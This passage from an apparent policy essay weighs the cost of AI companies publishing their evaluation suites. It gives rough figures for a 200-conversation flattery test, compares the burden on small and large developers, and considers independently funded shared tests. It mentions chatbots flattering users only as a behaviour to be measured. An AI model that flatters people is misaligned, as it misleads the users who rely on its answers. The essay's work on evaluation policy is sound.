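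Publishing the whole test suite would make gaps easier to find, but the company would still decide what went into it. Disclosure will probably work best when outsiders choose the tests, include difficult cases and run them on every major AI product. A company's own suite would be a useful addition, particularly for features its rivals lack.

### What publication would cost

No public accounts show what a company would spend on publishing its evaluations, but a rough estimate is possible. If checking each of the 200 flattery conversations for personal details and grading mistakes takes half an hour, the whole set would take 100 hours. Replacing 50 conversations every three months, at an hour each, would take another 200 hours a year. At $100 an hour, publishing this one test would cost $30,000 in the first year.

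| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $2 million | $500 million |
| Published tests | 5 | 100 |
| First-year cost | $150,000 | $3 million |
| Share of revenue | 7.5% | 0.6% |

These hours and wages are guesses, and a test that needs doctors to write its rubrics would cost far more. A company with a good private suite would already be doing some of this work. Even so, a rule requiring every company to publish and refresh its full suite would be a much greater burden on small developers than on large ones.

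A small developer might also have more to lose commercially by publishing its evaluations. Many start-ups build on the same few models as their competitors, so a carefully made evaluation suite may be one of the main things that sets their product apart, and a rival could quickly copy it once it was published.

Publishing only methods and results would be much cheaper. If writing up each test took a day, the small developer's five tests would cost about $4,000 at the same hourly rate. The developer could also use shared tests such as HealthBench and write new ones only for its product's distinctive features. California already requires less of developers with revenue of $500 million or less, and a rule on everyday behaviour could do the same, perhaps with an exception for products aimed at children or people in distress.

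For a large developer, the main obstacle would usually be staff time rather than money. Its specialists and lawyers would have to review the material in the weeks before a launch, when they are busiest, and someone would have to answer outside critics afterwards. Releasing transcripts from real users would add a lot to this work. The company could spread the work over the year by publishing the methods and results at launch and the retired test items later.

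Shared tests also need funding. New York City allocated $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grading, an increase of roughly 19% in its food safety budget according to Ho and colleagues. An independent body that tested every major chatbot for flattery would need a regular budget, and if developers funded it, the body would need protection from their influence.
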